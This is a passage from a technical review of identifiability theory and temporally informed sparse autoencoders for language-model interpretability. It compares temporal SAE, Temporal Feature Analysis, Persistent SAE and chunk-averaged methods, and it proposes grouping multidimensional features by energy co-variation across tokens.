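is never zero and doesn't factor into $c\,\alpha(a)\,\alpha(b)$. It then recovers each source up to an invertible function of that source alone. Gaussian sources don't qualify, because for them the derivative is constant. *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021) corrects the definition of the excluded near-Gaussian cases and proves a version with weaker conditions.

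The 2017 condition also excludes signals like those in the test example. If a component's sign is random at every step, $p(a,b)$ is the same for $a$ and $-a$, so for a smooth density the derivative is zero at $a=0$. Such a component can have strong energy coherence and still fall outside the theorem. Recovery may still be possible, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

Klindt, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding*, used the shape of the changes instead. Their slow variational autoencoder assumes Gaussian sources and changes with the density

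$$p(s_t\mid s_{t-1})\propto\exp\Big(-\lambda\sum_i|s_{t,i}-s_{t-1,i}|^{\alpha}\Big),\qquad \alpha<2 .$$

Small values of $\alpha$ mean that most changes are tiny and a few are large. The theorem assumes the same $\lambda$ for every source and shows that the sources can be recovered up to order and sign. Linear SFA can't separate any of the sources when they all have the same $\lambda$.

The proof first shows that any alternative solution must preserve lengths and distances, so it can only rotate or reflect the sources. If one source changes by 1 and the other does not change, the sum in the exponent is 1 when $\alpha=1$. After a rotation by 45 degrees, both coordinates change by 0.71 and the sum is 1.41, so the rotated solution assigns this change a different probability. When $\alpha=2$, the sum is 1 both before and after the rotation, which is why Gaussian changes cannot determine the rotation.

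Klindt and colleagues checked the assumption on more than 300,000 transitions of objects in natural video. The changes in position and size were very sparse, with $\alpha$ around 0.5, but they were not independent, since a moving object typically changes in both position and apparent size. The researchers acknowledge this and other violations, such as sources that are categories or angles.

Recovering individual axes is the wrong goal for a multidimensional feature. When a point jumps between places on a circle, both coordinates usually change together. The sparse model searches for preferred axes even though the circle may not have any.

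*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018) puts the two contrastive methods into one framework, in which the sources are independent given an extra variable, such as the segment or the past. The components of an irreducible feature generally still depend on each other given that variable.

### Recovering a block as a whole

A weaker guarantee suits such features better. von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, divide the sources into content $c$, which is identical in both members of a training pair, and style, which can differ. They call the content block-identifiable if a network's output $\hat c$ satisfies

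$$\hat c=h(c)$$

for some invertible function $h$. The output then contains all the information about the content and nothing else, but the coordinates inside the block can be anything.

One of their theorems concerns an encoder $g$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g(x)-g(\tilde x)\|^2-H\big(g(x)\big),$$

where $x$ and $\tilde x$ form a pair and $H$ is entropy. Any output that depended on style would differ within some pairs, so the first term removes style. The entropy term rewards spreading the outputs out, which prevents collapse and keeps all of the content. InfoNCE approximates this loss when it has many unrelated examples. The mixing must be smooth and invertible, every combination of source values must be possible, each style variable must change in some pairs, and the encoder needs as many outputs as there are content variables. The content variables may depend on one another in any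 way, and style may depend on content. This is a large advantage over the ICA theorems, because the parts of an irreducible feature are dependent by definition.

In simulations with five content and five style variables, the learned outputs explained at least 98% of the variance in content. They explained only 7% of the variance in style when all variables were independent, but 80% when style depended on content. The 80% figure is consistent with the theorem, because content then helps to predict style.

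Von Kügelgen and colleagues used rendered images to show how much the block depends on the changes in the data. They trained networks on pairs of altered images and then had a linear classifier identify the object. The classifier scored 0.42 when only the colours changed, 0.28 with large crops alone, and 0.97 with both.

When the pairs are consecutive time steps, the content is whatever stays exactly the same between them. A feature that drifts, however slowly, counts as style, so the theorem describes an idealised version of slowness.

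For a linear mixture of content $c$ and style $s$, $x=A_cc+A_ss$, a linear encoder recovers the content up to an invertible matrix. This determines the directions used to read the content from $x$, but not the subspace the content is written to, which is the column space of $A_c$. For any matrix $K$, replacing $s$ by $s+Kc$ and $A_c$ by $A_c-A_sK$ gives the same data and the same content, but can change that subspace. Requiring content and style to be uncorrelated removes this freedom. Grouping the decoder directions of a sparse autoencoder requires knowing the subspace the content is written to.

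### From two blocks to many

A pair of observations only shows which sources stayed the same and which changed, so this method divides the features into two blocks no matter how many features there are. If the topic, the language and the day of the week all stay constant while other things vary, the content block contains all three, and $h$ can mix them freely.

Later temporal results mostly involve a small number of blocks. *Learning Latent Dynamical Causal Processes for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction* (2026) concerns gene activity in cells under different perturbations. It proves that the unaffected part of a cell's state can be recovered as one block, up to an invertible linear map, and the affected variables individually, up to order and scale. *Towards Identifiability of Hierarchical Temporal Causal Representation Learning* (2025) arranges the hidden variables in layers and proves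 that each layer can be recovered as a block. But these blocks are levels of a hierarchy, so one layer could still contain many unrelated features.

Identifying many blocks requires many different patterns of change. *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Sparse Perturbations* (Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio, 2022) proves that if each perturbation changes one of several non-overlapping blocks, those blocks are identifiable. When perturbations overlap, the smallest shared blocks are identifiable. For instance, if one perturbation changes sources 1 to 3 and another changes sources 3 to 5, source 3 can be isolated.

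*CITRIS* (2022) comes closest to handling multidimensional features in time series. It allows a single factor to have several dimensions, such as the position of a ball, but it requires knowing which factors someone intervened on at each step. According to the survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023), it can't separate two factors if the interventions always affect both or neither. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025) tested CITRIS and found that it failed to recover the known factors from either real data or synthetic images.

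### More features than dimensions

All the ICA theorems above assume an invertible mixing, which rules out superposition. *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2025) faces this limit in applying temporal identifiability to language models. In its model, each hidden variable is a weighted sum of earlier variables and of other variables at the same token, plus noise. The paper proves that these variables can be recovered up to order and scale. On synthetic data with 128 to 1,024 dimensions, the recovered variables had an average correlation of about 0.9 with the true ones.

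They then trained the method on Pythia-160M, a small language model whose activations have 768 dimensions. A version with 768 variables fits the theorem, but most of their examples come from a version with 3,072 variables, where the mixing can't be invertible.

Their theorem also excludes multidimensional features. It requires that no variable have a neighbour directly linked to all of that variable's other neighbours. In the two-plane signal, $s_1$ and $s_2$ violate this condition.

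Research on overcomplete codes, which have more features than dimensions, relies on sparsity instead of temporal structure. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that one method of training sparse autoencoders recovers all the features if each activation is a sparse, non-negative combination of them and several other conditions hold. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) assumes that the features are independent and identically distributed, which rules out the co-activation needed for grouping.

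Even with a known dictionary, a point's code may not be unique. With unit directions along $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and the diagonal between them, the point $(1,\,0.5)$ is 1 times the horizontal direction plus 0.5 times the vertical one, but it is also 0.5 times the horizontal direction plus about 0.71 times the diagonal. Both codes use two latents and reconstruct the point exactly.

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) trained pairs of autoencoders on Pythia-160M that differed only in their random seed. Each autoencoder had 4,096 latents, of which 40 could be active at once. After the latents were matched, their directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.81, but only about 40% of the latents active in either code for a given token were active in both. Allowing negative activations raised this to 63%. A more powerful encoder made the codes almost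 identical on synthetic data but less consistent on Pythia.

They also proved that directions and codes are both nearly unique if the reconstruction error is low and the active latents are varied and distinct enough. Two of the conditions are important here. No two latents may always occur together. And for any combination $z$ of the latents active in either of two observed codes, the decoder $D$ must roughly preserve length:

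$$(1-\delta)\|z\|^2\le\|Dz\|^2\le(1+\delta)\|z\|^2 ,$$

with a small $\delta$.

A circle is likely to violate one of the two conditions. If two latents with signed activations span its plane, they are almost always active together. If 32 latents are spaced evenly around it, neighbouring directions are about 11 degrees apart, so subtracting one from the other leaves a vector close to zero, and $\delta$ has to be at least 0.98. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the multidimensional features that need grouping.

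Finding a stable plane would not show what it represents. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a circle can also arise when a layer compresses several correlated one-dimensional features. None of these results on overcomplete codes uses token order, so they don't guarantee that temporal coherence can recover many blocks from a residual stream in superposition.

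## Temporal priors in sparse autoencoders

Most proofs about temporal structure assume there is no superposition, and proofs about sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't take token order into account. Researchers have nevertheless trained SAEs with temporal priors, which are built-in assumptions about time.

### What a standard SAE assumes about time

An ordinary SAE already has a temporal prior, though a very plain one. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, derived it by reading the SAE loss as a probability model. Suppose that each activation vector is the decoder's output plus Gaussian noise, and let $\Omega(z_t)$ be the sparsity penalty on the code $z_t$ at token $t$. Minimising the squared error plus the penalty then gives the most probable codes if their prior probability is proportional to $e^{-\Omega(z_t)}$. The loss adds up the penalties of all the tokens, so the prior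 for a whole text is a product:

$$P(z_1,\dots,z_T)\propto\prod_{t=1}^{T}e^{-\Omega(z_t)} .$$

The prior therefore treats the codes at different tokens as independent draws from the same distribution. A latent that is active at ten consecutive tokens is as probable as one that is active, equally strongly, at ten scattered tokens. If the penalty is the sum of the activations, the prior also treats latents as independent of each other, so it assigns no extra probability to latents being active together. Lubana and colleagues contrast this prior with the activations of language models, whose statistics change along a text.

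But a prior is only a default, and data can override it. The encoder receives vectors that already contain information about the context, and nothing in the loss stops its latents from persisting. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, measured whether they do. For a latent $j$ with activation $f_j$ and unit decoder direction $d_j$, they took the projection $p_j(t)=d_j^\top x_t$ and computed

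$$R_j(\tau)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[p_j(t+\tau)\mid f_j(t)>0]-\mathbb{E}[p_j]}{\mathbb{E}[p_j(t)\mid f_j(t)>0]-\mathbb{E}[p_j]} .$$

A value of 1 means that the projection is as far above its average after $\tau$ tokens as it was when the latent was active, and 0 means that it has returned to its average.

As a control, they joined sentences from different documents so that neighbouring sentences never had the same source. This preserved the grammar and wording within each sentence but left no topic running through the text. In the small language models Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, the median persistence at lag $\tau$ fell roughly as $\tau^{-0.32}$ in real documents and as $\tau^{-0.9}$ in the shuffled ones. At these rates, a hundredfold increase in lag reduces persistence to 23% of its starting value in real documents and to less than 2% in shuffled ones. In real documents, persistence was still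 clearly above zero after 512 tokens.

So standard latents follow something that lasts as long as a document, even though their training doesn't use the order of the text. But their past activations improve reconstruction only slightly. When Luo and colleagues added each latent's previous activation to the reconstruction with a fitted weight, the error fell by at most 0.9% on Pythia and about 0.4% on Gemma. Activations from shuffled documents gave no improvement.

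The measure depends on the signed projection, so it is closer to value persistence than to energy coherence. In the two-plane test signal, a latent that responds to positive values of $s_1$ has $R_j=0$ at every lag above zero, because later values are as likely to be negative as positive. The measure would therefore not detect the persistence of the gate.

### A contrastive loss between adjacent tokens

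Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, assume that meaning usually lasts from one token to the next, while grammar and word choice change quickly. Their temporal SAE reserves 20% of its latents for high-level features. These latents are trained to reconstruct the activation vector as well as they can by themselves, and the full set is trained to reconstruct it too. This nested arrangement comes from the earlier Matryoshka SAE.

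Let $z_t$ be the code of the high-level latents and $s$ the cosine similarity. For a batch of $N$ pairs of adjacent tokens, training adds the loss

$$L_{\mathrm{contr}}=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp s\big(z_t^{(i)},z_{t-1}^{(i)}\big)}{\sum_{j}\exp s\big(z_t^{(i)},z_{t-1}^{(j)}\big)}$$

and a second term with the roles of the two tokens exchanged. This is InfoNCE, with the previous token as the related example and tokens from the other pairs as the unrelated ones, which prevent collapse. The remaining 80% of the latents have no temporal loss and can represent whatever the first group leaves out.

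The loss is fairly weak in this form. Activations are never negative, so the similarities lie between 0 and 1. In a batch of 1,000 pairs, each term of the loss is 6.9 with random guessing and still 5.9 with perfect separation. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that other formulas may suit sparse codes better.

The temporal SAEs were trained on layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 16,000 latents, of which 20 were active per token on average. They were compared with a Matryoshka SAE and a BatchTopK SAE, a standard type that keeps the largest activations across a batch. For tokens from exam questions, simple classifiers used the latents to predict the question's subject, which question the token came from, and the token's part of speech. The temporal SAE did clearly better than both others at predicting the subject and the question, and about as well at predicting part of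 speech. Its low-level latents alone were enough to recover part of speech.

Bhalla and colleagues measured smoothness by taking each active latent's largest change between adjacent tokens in a sequence, relative to the change in the activation vector at that step, and averaging over latents. Lower scores mean smoother latents.

| Model and SAE | High-level latents | Low-level latents | All latents |
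|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, temporal | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Pythia, Matryoshka | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Gemma, temporal | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Gemma, Matryoshka | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

(For the Matryoshka SAE, "high-level" means the part of the dictionary that also reconstructs by itself.)

The temporal loss hardly changes the average score over all latents. It mainly sorts them into a smoother group and a rougher group. The score also differs from slowness as SFA defines it. SFA scales every output to unit variance, whereas here halving a latent's activations is enough to halve its score.

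Bhalla and colleagues also tested steering, which means raising a latent's activation while the model writes. Another language model graded whether the text contained the latent's concept and whether it was coherent. Averaged over 30 latents, the high-level temporal ones gave a better trade-off between concept and coherence than those of two Matryoshka SAEs. At high strength, steering with a medical latent from a Matryoshka SAE produced repeated digits, while steering with its temporal counterpart still produced a case report. The comparison somewhat disadvantages one Matryoshka SAE, because each latent was graded against its own description and that SAE's descriptions were more specific, which made them harder to satisfy.

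In the ablations on Pythia, accuracy depended on the choice of lag. Drawing the related example at random from the previous two dozen tokens, instead of using the adjacent token, raised accuracy at identifying the question by 0.11, lowered accuracy on parts of speech by 0.10, and barely changed accuracy on subjects. Making half the latents high-level had similar effects. Replacing the contrastive loss with a plain penalty on squared change reduced the smoothness of the high-level latents by 0.07, accuracy on subjects by 0.07, and accuracy on questions by 0.10. Since reconstruction prevents complete collapse even with the plain penalty, the unrelated examples in the contrastive loss evidently do more than prevent collapse.

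### A predictable part and a novel part

Lubana and colleagues took a different approach, which they call Temporal Feature Analysis. It splits the code at each token into a predictable part and a novel part with a shared dictionary $D$:

$$\hat x_t=D\,(z^{\mathrm p}_t+z^{\mathrm n}_t),\qquad z^{\mathrm n}_t=\sigma\big(D^\top(x_t-Dz^{\mathrm p}_t)\big).$$

An attention layer computes the predictable part, $z^{\mathrm p}_t$, as a weighted average of codes from earlier tokens. The function $\sigma$ keeps only the largest activations, so the novel part is sparse, while the predictable part can be dense. The assumption of independence over time applies only to the novel part, and Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that it may not hold there either.

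"Predictable" is used loosely here, because the attention weights depend on the current activation $x_t$, which a true forecast couldn't use. The layer can therefore give most weight to earlier tokens that resemble the current one.

They trained the method on a billion tokens from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. On web text it explained 79% of the variance, the same as their BatchTopK SAE. The predictable part contributed about 80% of the reconstruction's length but alone explained only 17% of the variance, compared with 66% for the novel part. They say this is because the predictable part carries the slow, average content of the activations.

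To check this, they applied a Fourier transform to the activations along short stories and split the result into slow and fast parts with equal energy. They then compared each part with the codes using centred kernel alignment, a score that is 1 when two representations have the same pattern of similarities between tokens.

| Code | Similarity to slow part | Similarity to fast part |
|---|---|---|
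| Predictable | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Novel | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Three standard SAEs | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |

The separation is clear, but some of it comes from the method's design. A weighted average over earlier tokens tends to change slowly regardless of its inputs, which is why SFA requires its functions to use only the current input. The temporal SAE meets that requirement, but Temporal Feature Analysis doesn't.

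Two other results are harder to attribute to smoothing. In 50 synthetic stories, predictable codes were much more similar within an event than between events, so they changed when the story moved to a new event. In another test, the model read a random walk over a 3 × 3 grid of words and learned which words were neighbours. Replacing the predictable code at the last token with another word's code shifted the model's next-word predictions to the new word's neighbours for four of the nine words. Two of the four also responded to a change in the novel code, while changing the codes of standard SAEs had essentially no such effect.

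The predictable code mostly used about 2,000 dictionary directions and the novel code about 8,000 others, although the loss did not require this division. Within a text, the predictable codes had an effective rank of only 20 to 30, so they roughly form a single subspace containing everything that changes slowly in the passage. The method does not separate a topic from a speaker's role, or either of these from a day of the week.

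### One decay rate per latent

Luo and colleagues objected that both designs decide beforehand which part of the code should be slow. In their Persistent SAE, each latent learns its own timescale. An encoder computes a sparse activation $a_j(t)$, and the latent adds it to a running state:

$$h_j(t)=\lambda_j\,h_j(t-1)+(1-\lambda_j)\,a_j(t),\qquad \hat x_t=W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,h(t)+b_{\mathrm{dec}} .$$

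The first equation is Földiák's trace, with a separate $\lambda_j$ for each latent instead of the single constant $\eta$. The trace is used in the reconstruction rather than in the learning rule. Training raises $\lambda_j$ if carrying an activation forward helps reconstruct later tokens, and lowers $\lambda_j$ otherwise.

The SAEs had 16,384 latents and trained on about half a billion tokens, in sequences of 256. They explained about as much variance as a BatchTopK SAE. The state has 400 to 600 non-zero entries per token, compared with about 22 new activations, but most of them are small remnants. Using only the 20 largest entries reduced the explained variance from 93% to 92% on Pythia and from 73% to 69% on Gemma.

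On Pythia-160M, the median $\lambda_j$ was about 0.13, and 90% of the values lay between roughly 0.03 and 0.46. Initializing every $\lambda_j$ at 0.1 or at 0.9 hardly changed the result, nor did varying the sequence length between 32 and 512 tokens. Latents with larger $\lambda_j$ also had larger $R_j$, so the learned rates reflect a property of the activations.

But even the states of the slow latents decay quickly. In the examples Luo and colleagues list from the slowest 1%, $\lambda_j$ is between 0.37 and 0.70 on Pythia, so the state halves within two tokens. On Gemma it is between 0.77 and 0.92, which gives half-lives of about three to eight tokens. In one experiment, the slow states still helped to reveal a malicious instruction 350 tokens after it appeared. Even at $\lambda_j=0.92$, less than a trillionth of the original state would be left by then. Luo and colleagues think the effect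 comes from both the carried state and renewed activation of the same latents, but at these decay rates it must be almost entirely due to renewed activation.

To test what the slow latents represent, they joined exam questions from different subjects and trained a classifier to identify the current subject. The scores below are for Gemma. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Code used by the classifier | 1% of latents | All latents |
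|---|---|---|
| Persistent SAE, slowest latents first | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Persistent SAE, random latents | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| BatchTopK SAE, random latents | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| The same BatchTopK SAE, averaged with $\lambda=0.9$, random latents | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| The same BatchTopK SAE, averaged with learned rates, slowest first | 0.55 | 0.81 |

Choosing latents by $\lambda_j$ worked nearly as well as choosing them using the subject labels. Adding learned rates to an already trained SAE didn't have this effect, so the encoder and the rates have to be trained together. But a standard SAE with every latent averaged at the same fixed rate scored highest in the table, although the averaging ruined its reconstruction. Averaging over tokens therefore brings out much of the subject information, and the Persistent SAE's contribution is to concentrate it in a few latents.

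The raw activations, before averaging, support this reading. In one text that joined four subjects, similarity was 0.57 higher within a subject than between subjects for the slow states, but only 0.03 higher for the raw activations of the same latents.

Luo and colleagues also found that $\lambda_j$ grows with the size of the language model. The median rose from 0.125 in Pythia-160M to 0.338 in Pythia-12B, and its rank correlation with parameter count was 0.93 across ten models from three families. They suggest that larger models keep track of longer contexts, but they haven't tested this. The trend could also come from the SAEs, which all had the same number of latents and allowed 20 new activations per token, even though larger models tend to have wider residual streams. If 20 activations describe a large model's vector less completely, activations left over from earlier tokens become more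 useful, which alone could raise $\lambda_j$.

### Where the results conflict

Luo and colleagues also trained the other two methods to compare them with their own. Their smoothness result for the temporal SAE on Pythia was the opposite of the original result.

| Study and model | High-level latents | Low-level latents |
|---|---|---|
| Bhalla and colleagues, Pythia | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Luo and colleagues, Pythia | 0.18 | 0.11 |
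| Bhalla and colleagues, Gemma | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Luo and colleagues, Gemma | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Both papers use the same definition of smoothness, layers, 20% split and number of active latents, but training differed in some ways. Luo and colleagues used a version of Pythia trained on deduplicated text and gave the two reconstruction losses weights of 0.2 and 0.8, while the original equation has no weights. They trained on half a billion tokens, and Bhalla and colleagues don't state how many they used. But Luo and colleagues used the same weights and number of tokens for Gemma, where their result matched the original, so neither is a convincing explanation by itself.

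The score's dependence on scale could be involved, since the high-level latents would look rougher if their activations were larger in one run than in the other. The two Pythia values may also be in the wrong columns, and the score for all latents, 0.13, is compatible with either order. Luo and colleagues' appendix describes the high-level latents as smooth by design, which fits their Gemma result but not their Pythia one. Only the Gemma result has support from both studies.

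Luo and colleagues found that $R_j$ did not clearly separate the temporal SAE's high-level latents from its low-level ones. This doesn't directly contradict the original results, because $R_j$ measures the activation vector along a decoder direction, while the contrastive loss acts on the encoder's output. They also found less information about subjects in the high-level latents than the original results would suggest, but they drew latents at random from the high-level group, whereas Bhalla and colleagues used the labels to pick the most informative latents for their small classifiers.

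The results for Temporal Feature Analysis also differ between studies. In the original study, it explained as much variance as a BatchTopK SAE. In Luo and colleagues' version, on the same layer of Gemma, it explained 62% of the variance and the BatchTopK SAE explained 73%. On Pythia, the figures were 91% and 94%. The two studies used different test texts, but each tested both methods on the same texts, so the choice of texts doesn't explain why the studies disagree about how the methods compare.

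The smaller token budget might explain the gap in reconstruction. Luo and colleagues trained on half as many tokens as Lubana and colleagues, with a lower learning rate, and their attention layer had about 1.07 billion parameters, more than two for every training token. Lubana and colleagues also describe unstable training, in which the novel part dominates at first and the predictable part takes over only later. On Llama models, the predictable part often failed to take over until they replaced a fixed number of active latents per token with the BatchTopK rule. Luo and colleagues used a fixed number. Their result shows that the method reconstructs worse on a small token budget, but a longer run might well close the gap.

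### Averaging over turns and chunks

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, question whether adjacent tokens are the right place to look for lasting features. They observe that latents for concepts commonly fire at scattered positions across a context instead of varying smoothly. They give no measurements, but Luo and colleagues' data support this observation. The Persistent SAE's slower latents fire more often than expected at punctuation marks and conjunctions. Before averaging, its slowest latents on Pythia have a smoothness score of 0.21, compared with 0.15 for a standard SAE (higher is rougher).

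When a latent fires on scattered tokens, any measure that compares adjacent tokens understates how persistent its topic is. Suppose a topic takes up 1% of all text, in passages of about 100 tokens, and a latent fires at random on one in ten tokens of these passages. Its autocorrelation at lag one is only 0.10, even though the topic almost always continues to the next token. But the autocorrelation fades as slowly as the topic does, and is still 0.08 at a lag of 20 tokens. The objection therefore applies more strongly to a loss on adjacent tokens than to temporal co-variation in general.

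Der and colleagues trained an SAE on the average activation $\bar x$ over one turn of a conversation, with the usual loss $\|\bar x-\hat{\bar x}\|^2$. They used 1.6 million turns from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and 32,768 latents, of which 128 were active on average. A language model then judged which list of latent descriptions covered a turn's characteristics more completely, and it chose the turn-averaged latents in 88% of the comparisons. These latents were worse for identifying a particular turn. Given their descriptions, the model picked the right turn out of ten 74% of the time, compared with 95% for the most strongly active latents of a per-token SAE.

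Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, have a different complaint, which is that token-level losses reward wording and formatting as well as meaning. They trained SAEs on averages over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens from Qwen3.5-9B-Base. One version, Mean-Chunk, reconstructs the chunk's own average $\mu_A$. Another, Cross-Chunk, predicts the average $\mu_B$ of the neighbouring chunk, and vice versa:

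$$L_{\mathrm{cross}}=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\|\hat y(\mu_A)-\mu_B\|^2+\|\hat y(\mu_B)-\mu_A\|^2\Big],$$

leaving out a scale factor and a term that revives unused latents. (A third version combines the two tasks.) The target is an activation of the language model, which training the SAE can't change, so a constant output would predict it poorly and collapse is not a danger. The language model also processes the two chunks separately. Its attention therefore can't copy information from one to the other, and whatever the averages share must come from the text.

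A blinded test found a stable high-level concept in 34.8% of randomly chosen Mean-Chunk latents, compared with 17.2% for a BatchTopK SAE. In a search for passages from the same document with few words in common, Cross-Chunk ranked the right passage in its top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the temporal SAE. The temporal SAE still did better than the BatchTopK SAE, which gives some independent support for the contrastive loss.

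Wang and colleagues also used a form of the shuffled-document control. They measured how often a latent fires in both of two adjacent chunks, then subtracted the rate for length-matched chunks taken from shuffled documents. Without the subtraction, a latent that fires nearly everywhere would count as persistent. Cross-Chunk had the largest difference.

### Sorting by timescale

The two-plane test signal can show how these designs would handle multidimensional features. Suppose four non-negative latents code each plane, one for each component's positive direction and one for its negative direction, and the other features in the signal each last a single step.

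In a temporal SAE, two successive codes from the same open plane have an average cosine similarity of 0.41. Codes from different planes have a similarity of zero, as do successive codes of the short features. The contrastive loss therefore favours making the latents of both planes high-level, which puts all eight latents into one group.

The Persistent SAE would sort them differently but would not separate them any better. All eight latents would get a $\lambda_j$ of zero, like the short features, although the gates stay open for about 11 steps. This is because the phase takes an unrelated value at every step, so carrying the previous activation forward only adds error. Keeping the phase fixed while a gate is open would not necessarily raise $\lambda_j$, because the current token already determines the point on the circle. Carrying the activation forward would help mainly if the sparsity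 limit were too tight to encode that point again at every step.

Temporal Feature Analysis would also treat planes A and B alike, whether or not its attention layer assigns the current point to the predictable part. It may do so if an earlier point is close to the current one, even though past points don't predict the next phase.

Averages are a problem for a different reason. The average of 11 random points on a circle typically lies 0.30 radii from the centre. Similarly, the average for a passage that mentions several weekdays would lie inside the weekday circle, so a turn-averaged or chunk-level SAE could lose the individual days.

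None of the designs can distinguish the grouping {1,2}, {3,4} from {1,3}, {2,4}, because both planes have the same timescale. If the timescales differed, sorting by $\lambda_j$ might separate some features, but a dictionary of thousands of latents will contain many unrelated latents with similar rates. Luo and colleagues tried giving whole groups of latents a shared $\lambda$, but they formed the groups by index number. With 100 groups, the 95th percentile of the rates fell from 0.44 to 0.18, presumably because each group mixed fast and slow latents.

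Grouping latents into subspaces requires a statistic for each pair of latents rather than a timescale for each latent. In their appendix, Luo and colleagues count how often two latents activate within 16 tokens of each other, which is one such statistic.

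## Could co-variation across token positions group features?

Latents can fire near each other for many reasons, so it matters under what conditions a count of such pairs would identify a subspace.

A hypothesis by Engels and colleagues helps to make this precise. They suppose that the residual stream at token $t$ is a sum of many low-dimensional features,

$$x_t=\sum_i V_i\,f_i(t),$$

where the columns of $V_i$ span the subspace of feature $i$. Each feature is irreducible, the subspaces are nearly perpendicular to one another, and most features are zero at any given token. One can then write $f_i(t)=g_i(t)\,u_i(t)$, with a gate $g_i$ and a value $u_i$, which separates the two things that can change along a text.

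### Four premises

Temporal grouping would work if four things were true:

1. A multidimensional feature stays active over a run of tokens.
2. Its value moves within the subspace during the run.
3. Different features have different gates.
4. The dictionary gives each subspace stable components, so that the same latents code it from one token to the next.

The two-plane test signal satisfies all four if its true components serve as the dictionary. The energy correlation between any two of its components, at any lag above zero, is then

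$$E_{jk}(\tau)=0.64\;\mathrm{corr}\big(g_j(t),\,g_k(t+\tau)\big),$$

where $g_j$ is the gate of the plane that contains component $j$. This gives the familiar 0.58 at lag one for two components of the same plane, and zero for components of different planes.

The right-hand side depends only on the gates. If a gate closed after a single token and reopened at random, the correlation would be zero at every lag, so gates must stay open for runs of tokens. Unrelated features must also have different gates, because the correlation can't separate them if they share one.

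A lag is useful only if the value changes during a run while the gate persists. If the value stays fixed during each run, the lagged correlation in the test signal is no better than the correlation within a single token. The temporal SAEs of Bhalla and colleagues are based on almost the opposite assumption, that the high-level variables themselves stay the same.

### The procedure

A procedure follows fairly directly from the premises:

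1. Run an SAE over whole documents, keeping the tokens in order, and record the activation of every latent.
2. For each pair of latents, average the energy correlation over a set of lags $L$ (say, 1 to 16 tokens) and over both directions:
$$C_{jk}=\frac{1}{2|L|}\sum_{\tau\in L}\big(E_{jk}(\tau)+E_{kj}(\tau)\big).$$
3. Link the pairs whose score exceeds a threshold, and take each connected cluster as a candidate group.
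4. Rebuild the activation vectors from the latents of one cluster alone, at every token where at least one of them is active, and test whether the resulting cloud of points is irreducible.

The last two steps follow Engels and colleagues, but use $C_{jk}$ instead of the cosine similarity between decoder directions. An SAE with 16,384 latents has 134 million pairs, but only a few latents are active at any token, so the counting is feasible.

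For the test of irreducibility, Engels and colleagues turned the two conditions of their definition into scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two parts of the feature, over all ways of rotating and splitting it:

$$S(f)=\min I(a;b).$$

A value near zero means that some rotation makes the parts independent. For a cloud of points in a plane, they tried 1,000 angles. At each angle, they sorted the points into a 40 × 40 grid and computed the mutual information from the counts.

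The mixture index is the largest share of points that fits into a narrow band:

$$M_\epsilon(f)=\max_{v,c}\;P\Big(|v\cdot f+c|<\epsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(v\cdot f+c)^2\big]}\Big).$$

They found the band by gradient descent, with $\epsilon=0.1$. A high $M$ means that many points lie close to a line, which suggests that the feature has a lower-dimensional part. A good candidate for a multidimensional feature therefore has a high $S$ and a low $M$. In their synthetic examples, an irreducible feature had $S=2.68$ bits and $M=0.18$, and a reducible one had $S=0.37$ bits and $M=0.64$.

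Real features are less clear-cut. The weekday cluster in GPT-2 had a separability index ($S$) of 0.95 bits and a mixture index ($M$) of 0.48. Seven isolated, equally common days would have a mixture index of 2/7, or 0.29, so the real days are noticeably closer to a mixture than this ideal case. Engels and colleagues ranked 1,000 clusters by the product of $S$ and $1-M$, and the weekdays came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. The months fell to 105th when the two scores were combined differently. The indices are useful for drawing up a shortlist, but any particular cutoff would be hard to defend.

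This test matters more for temporal grouping than for grouping by direction. Suppose a cluster has nine latents for nine words on one topic, with perpendicular directions, equal frequencies and only one active at a time. Along the direction of any one latent, the points from the other eight all lie at zero, so the mixture index is 8/9, or 0.89, and the test rejects the cluster. However, Engels and colleagues computed the indices only for two-dimensional projections and averaged the results, and projecting nine separate axes onto a plane can make the points look much less like a mixture.

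### Weekdays appear on isolated tokens

The weekday feature, the best-known multidimensional feature, fits the first premise badly. A sentence such as "The committee meets on Tuesday to discuss the budget" contains one weekday, and the words around it are about something else. The gate opens for only one token, so the lagged energies contain almost no information about the weekday plane.

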